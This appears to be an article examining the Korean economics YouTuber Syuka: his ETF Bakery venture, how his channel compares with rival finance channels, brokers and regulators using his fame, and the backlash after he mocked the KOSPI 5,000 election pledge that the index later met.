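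ETF Bakery reopened on 10 December as a permanent shop near Anguk Station, in the old centre of Seoul. It had seats, speciality coffee and a proper queueing system, and most items cost between 1,000 and 3,000 won. Creatrip's *ETF Bakery Opens Flagship Store in Anguk* reports that Glow Seoul had raised some prices to improve quality while keeping costs near 50 percent of the price of its main products. If "costs" means ingredients, as it usually does in Korean catering, the shop was spending a larger share of its sales on them than the 25 to 40 percent Samil PwC gives for bakeries. At that level, a bakery makes money only if its wages and rent are unusually low for its sales. If it lasts, the Anguk shop will therefore be a more useful test of low prices than the pop-up, although it was also already famous when it opened.

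Syuka's part in the second shop is unclear. Creatrip calls it Glow Seoul's bakery and doesn't mention him. The Asia Business Daily's *ETF Has Even Come Out as Bread Now?*, about a promotion there in February 2026, doesn't mention him either. The fund company Korea Investment Trust Management was selling boxes of four cream buns, one each for Nvidia, TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML, to advertise an exchange-traded fund that invests in semiconductor companies. It is also unclear how the shop fared after that.

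Syuka had said before the opening that cheap bread might "shake up the market a little", and some prices did fall afterwards. In February 2026 Paris Baguette, the largest bakery chain, announced a 1,000-won croissant and cuts of up to 40 percent on 11 products. But flour and sugar companies had just lowered their prices by 3 to 5 percent after a price-fixing investigation, and The Asia Business Daily's *"1,000-Won Croissant" Too... Paris Baguette Cuts Bread and Cake Prices* links the chain's decision to those reductions and to customers looking for value. Cheaper flour and sugar could not pay for a 40 percent cut, so the chain was probably also competing for those customers.

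Cheap bread was already becoming more popular before Syuka sold any. Own-brand products at the convenience-store chain CU rose from 9.4 percent of bread sales in 2023 to 21 percent in the first nine months of 2025, according to Inside Retail Asia's *Budget bakery boom as Koreans turn to convenience store bread* (2025). Syuka's pop-up was open for little more than a week of that time. Bakery prices were still rising in August 2026, when Financial News' *Did They Accidentally Add a Zero?* (2026) reported on a photograph circulating online of a loaf priced at 16,000 won.

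## Syuka's place among Korean economic communicators

One customer bought ETF Bakery's cheap bread because she trusted Syuka, who had earned that trust by explaining the economy. He has many competitors in that field. In June 2021 Park listed eight popular stock-market channels, the smallest with 161,000 subscribers. Three of the smaller ones had "Super Ant" in their names, the Korean label for a private investor who has made a fortune in shares. Their hosts presented their own profits as the reason to listen, whereas Syuka had been a fund manager.

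### Three channels compared

SamproTV, also called Three Pros in English-language articles, and Jun's Economy Lab make good comparisons because their hosts came to the subject by different routes. In the table, the details of SamproTV come from The Korea Herald's *Meet ant investors' YouTube guru* (2021) and those of Jun's Economy Lab from IQ.wiki's *Ingu Jun*. The 2021 subscriber counts come from Park, and the 2024 counts from The Asia Business Daily's *YouTube Channel Korea's First Listed Project Fails*.

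| | Syuka World | SamproTV | Jun's Economy Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main host | former fund manager | economist and former radio host | graduate in elementary education |
| Format | weekly live talk by one presenter, plus videos | live shows three times a day with expert guests (January 2021) | commentary by the host, plus interviews (August 2025) |
| Purpose | to make economics and current affairs easy and entertaining | to help retail investors understand the market | to give forecasts and investment strategies |
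| Subscribers, June 2021 | 1.55 million | 1.42 million | – |
| Subscribers, early 2024 | 3.04 million | 2.37 million | – |

Kim Dong-hwan started SamproTV as a podcast because the interviews on his radio programme were too short. By January 2021 each of the three daily shows ran for more than 90 minutes. Most guests were Korean analysts, though foreigners such as the investor Jim Rogers occasionally appeared. Kim and his two co-hosts take the roles of expert, intermediate and beginner, so when a guest uses an unfamiliar term, one of them is there to ask what it means. Syuka presents alone and doesn't read the chat, so he has to guess where viewers will get lost.

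The two programmes had similar live audiences. SamproTV had up to 60,000 viewers at a time in January 2021, and Syuka's Sunday evening broadcast usually had 40,000 to 50,000 that June. But by Park's averages, a Syuka World video had about eleven times as many views as a SamproTV one. SamproTV had posted nearly six times as many videos. An explanation of why bread is expensive also stays useful for longer than an analyst's comments on one day's trading, many of which are useless by the end of the week.

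SamproTV's owners also tried to take the company public. It had sales of 28.1 billion won and an operating profit of 7.6 billion won in 2022, and investors had valued it at 300 billion won. The Korea Exchange rejected the listing in early 2024, reportedly because the listing committee doubted that the company could stay profitable. It had no clear source of income besides advertising. The same doubt would apply at least as strongly to Syuka World, which relies on one presenter, while SamproTV has three.

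Jun's Economy Lab is closer to investment advice than Syuka World is. Its host, Jeon In-gu, trained as a primary school teacher but forecasts markets, while Syuka, a former fund manager, explains subjects such as earthquakes, martial law and the price of bread. In August 2025 Jeon visited the Denny's where Jensen Huang started the chipmaker Nvidia and discussed what to expect from the company's next earnings. The same month he interviewed an executive who predicted that Bitcoin would rise a great deal over the next decade. IQ.wiki specialises in cryptocurrency, so its examples may exaggerate how often he covers it.

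Syuka is better described as a general explainer and entertainer than as a stock picker, at least on his main channel. The description fits Money Comics less well, since most of the live shows on its timetable were about shares. He has also given market outlooks at a stockbroker's request. He has a close counterpart in France, HugoDécrypte, who makes short, neutral explanations of politics and world affairs. Reuters Institute's *How news creators are impacting politics and media around the world* (2026) reports that HugoDécrypte reaches 28 percent of French people under 35.

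### Who gained from using Syuka's name

In August 2021, the broker eBest Investment & Securities featured Syuka on its YouTube channel, Irion. He made two videos there with the firm's head of research and Yeom Seung-hwan, a director with a following among beginners. One was about how the influx of small investors had changed the market, and the other was about "investment keywords that beat the market" for the rest of the year. In *What Are Shuka and Yeom Seunghwan's Second Half Outlooks?*, Gong quotes an eBest official who stressed that individual investors knew Syuka and Yeom well.

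Park reports in *Ebest Investment & Securities' YouTube Channel 'Irion' Surpasses 50,000 Subscribers* that Irion had reached only 50,000 subscribers the previous October. A broker earns commission when its customers trade, so eBest had an interest in Syuka's much larger audience. Gong does not say whether eBest paid him.

Other brokers had the same idea. Oh reports in *Kiwoom Securities Releases First Episode of 'Sinsamansa' on Official YouTube Channel* that Kiwoom had given a show a year earlier to Shin Saimdang, who then had 900,000 subscribers, more than any other economics YouTuber. Brokers need outsiders less now. Samsung Securities used entertainment to build its own channel to a size not far behind Syuka World. The channel passed 3 million subscribers in May 2026, and The Asia Business Daily credits AI-made music videos and a series in which influencers work at the firm for a day.

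Television made Syuka familiar to people who would never choose a video about interest rates. MyDramaList's *Syuka* lists him as a regular on all four seasons of *March of the Ants*, a show about investing in shares, in 2020 and 2021, and as a main host of the survival game *Bloody Game*. He has also been a guest on talk shows, a contestant on *King of Mask Singer* and a guest actor in a drama. The entertainment shows gave him publicity, but they booked him for his fame rather than his views on economics.

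Syuka's most official recognition came on 6 September 2023, when the Financial Supervisory Service, which oversees Korean banks, brokers and insurers, made him its financial education ambassador. The agency told Asia Economy that his role and image suited its work on protecting consumers. He was to help make promotional videos and attend events. At a meeting that June, officials had discussed how to make the agency's education programmes better known, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Vice Chairman holds financial education council meeting* (2023).

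In January 2024 the authorities released a video in which Syuka explains why people need financial education and recommends the agency's online education centre. They showed it on the platform screen doors of seven subway stations popular with young people and on televisions in the branches of financial firms. They also planned four videos in which experts would answer questions about the financial worries of people in their twenties and thirties, some of whom were borrowing heavily to invest, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Shuka" Introduces the "e-Geumyung Education Center"*. The authorities used Syuka to promote the website and left the advice to experts. His appointment is good evidence of his reach and respectable image, but the agency was not endorsing his judgement of markets.

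In June 2026 the *YouTube Impact Report 2025*, which YouTube commissioned from the consultancy Oxford Economics, presented Syuka World as an example of trust between creators and viewers. The Korea Times' *YouTube creators pump $2.3 bil. into Korean economy, report says* explains the choice by the channel's expertise and careful fact-checking, while Herald Business' *'Impact Report 2025' examines economic and cultural influence* mentions only its accessible language. The claim about accessible language is much easier to defend, given that Syuka had shown the wrong map and the doctored WHO logo in 2025.

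The report also found that 75 percent of Koreans who use YouTube for news think it provides high-quality current affairs information. Oxford Economics' *YouTube's Creator Economy Impact* describes the firm's survey of 3,000 users in South Korea, a respectable sample. But people who thought YouTube's news was poor would mostly get their news elsewhere, so that figure would leave out their opinions. The Reuters Institute surveyed the general population in 48 markets, with less favorable results. People often found news creators more entertaining and easier to understand than traditional media, but also less trustworthy and less impartial. YouTube profits when people find creators entertaining and easy to understand, and it has good reason to publish a report that counters doubts about their trustworthiness and impartiality.

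### The KOSPI 5,000 pledge

Syuka's authority on markets had faced a harder test a few months before that report. The KOSPI (Korea Composite Stock Price Index) tracks the combined market value of the companies on the Korea Exchange's main board, with their value on 4 January 1980 set at 100. The larger a company is, the more its share price moves the index.

The index can rise because companies earn more or because investors pay more for each won of earnings. Lee Jae-myung, a Democratic Party politician, had long argued that investors paid too little for Korean shares, a gap Koreans call the "Korea discount". In December 2021, during his first presidential campaign against the conservatives, he said on SamproTV that 5,000 was "not such a difficult goal". According to Hwang's *Lee Jae-myung*, he reasoned that if share prices rose to 17 or 18 times expected earnings, the index would gain 50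 percent and pass 4,000. The index was then at about 3,000, so that gain would have taken it to about 4,500, and companies would have had to earn more for it to reach 5,000.

Lee lost that election but repeated the pledge in 2025. On 21 April, Syuka discussed it on Money Comics in a segment called "The Era of Election Pledges – 'Again, KOSPI 5000'". When another guest asked whether it was possible, he pretended to be shocked that anyone would criticise a candidate's promises. He listed Lee's policies, including tougher punishment for share-price manipulation and changes to company law, clapped, and said the KOSPI "only needs to rise exactly 100%". Financial News' *Economic YouTuber Syuka World, Who Mocked "Presidential Election Theme Stock"* (2026) also describes him covering his face with his hand.

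He then called the KOSPI itself the "presidential election theme stock". Before elections, Korean speculators buy theme stocks, which are shares in companies linked, often loosely, to a candidate who might win. The joke was that Lee had turned the whole market into a theme stock. "Until you get elected, you can dream," he added, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KOSPI 5000?*.

Lee won, and the index closed at 2,770.84 on 4 June, the day after the vote, according to The Young Reporter's *South Korea Presidential Election 2025* (2025). On 22 January 2026 it passed 5,000 during trading for the first time, though it closed at 4,952.53. Anyone who had taken Syuka's joke as a tip and bought a fund tracking the index would have roughly doubled their money in nine months. An index fund that Lee bought during the campaign had returned more than 100 percent.

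Syuka posted a video about the boom on 27 January. Its title referred to Samsung Electronics, whose market value had passed 1,000 trillion won, and to the memory-chip maker SK Hynix. He called the rise "really unbelievable" and said nobody had imagined it. Viewers complained that he had kept "KOSPI 5000" out of the title and thumbnail. Others revisited the April segment, which had turned out to be embarrassingly wrong. Koreans call returning to an old post that proved right or wrong a pilgrimage. Also on 27 January, he joined 18 other creators and industry representatives at the presidential office, where he advised Lee's staff to discuss policy with young people in their own language.

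Doubting the forecast was reasonable. To double within a five-year presidential term, the index had to rise by about 15 percent a year. It had first passed 2,000 in 2007 and was still just under 2,500 when Syuka spoke, a gain of about a quarter in almost eighteen years. Many other people doubted the forecast too, some with much less reason. The Asia Business Daily's *'KOSPI 5000'?* recalls that the conservative leader Jang Donghyuk said in October 2025 that the index would never reach 5,000. It had already risen by more than a third since April.

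The scorn is harder to defend, mainly because Syuka's job is to explain things. Lee's policies offered a former fund manager a good subject. Many investors pay less for Korean shares because controlling families can run companies at other shareholders' expense. A change to company law that July addressed this problem directly by extending directors' duty of loyalty to shareholders. Syuka could have estimated how much of the 100 percent such a change might deliver and how much would have to come from profits, but in the lines that newspapers quote, he only makes the list sound silly.

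The later rise did not settle that question either. Market experts credited the government's efforts to raise shareholder returns, but also a recovery in semiconductors, expected profits from AI, and money moving out of property after new lending rules. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix came to make up more than half of the index, so demand for their memory chips could raise it substantially without any change to company law. Lee's supporters could fairly say that he had reached his target, but they could not show that his reforms had caused most of the rise.

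Syuka replied on 29 January in a long post on his channel's community board. He wrote that people were judging him by edited clips from entertainment segments about the stock market, and that anyone who watched the whole segment would see he had not meant to mock. He also denied taking political sides, saying that critics had called him left-leaning and right-leaning at the same time. He wrote that passing 5,000 deserved to be "praised a hundred times over".

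His complaint about clips is partly fair, since a few lines can lose the tone of a long comic conversation. But it is hard to imagine a context in which the clapping and the hand over the face were not some kind of mockery. A more believable defence is that he was making fun of campaign promises in general, which would fit both the segment's title and his pretended shock at the other guest. That would make him impartial, as he claims to be, though still scornful. Viewers could at least check for themselves, because the segment was still online, unlike the broadcast with his remark about martial law, which he had hidden.

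The bigger weakness in his reply is that he defended the segment as entertainment, although Asia Economy quotes him explaining his refusal to take sides by saying that he considered himself a journalist. A programme can be both journalism and entertainment, and his popularity depends on the mixture. But viewers need some way to tell whether a remark about the market is a joke or a former fund manager's opinion, especially when he delivers both in the same tone.

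The KOSPI fell 22 percent in July 2026, its worst month since the global financial crisis (Lee and Cha, 2026, *Crushed by Kospi rout, angry Koreans rip Lee*). In April 2025 Syuka had joked about the idea that the index could reach 5,000. The fall does not vindicate him, because the index still ended the month at 6,595.45, almost a third above that level. The losses fell on people who had bought late. Retail investors put about 78 trillion won into KOSPI shares in May and June, some of it borrowed. For them, what Syuka said about the market in those two months matters far more than his earlier joke.
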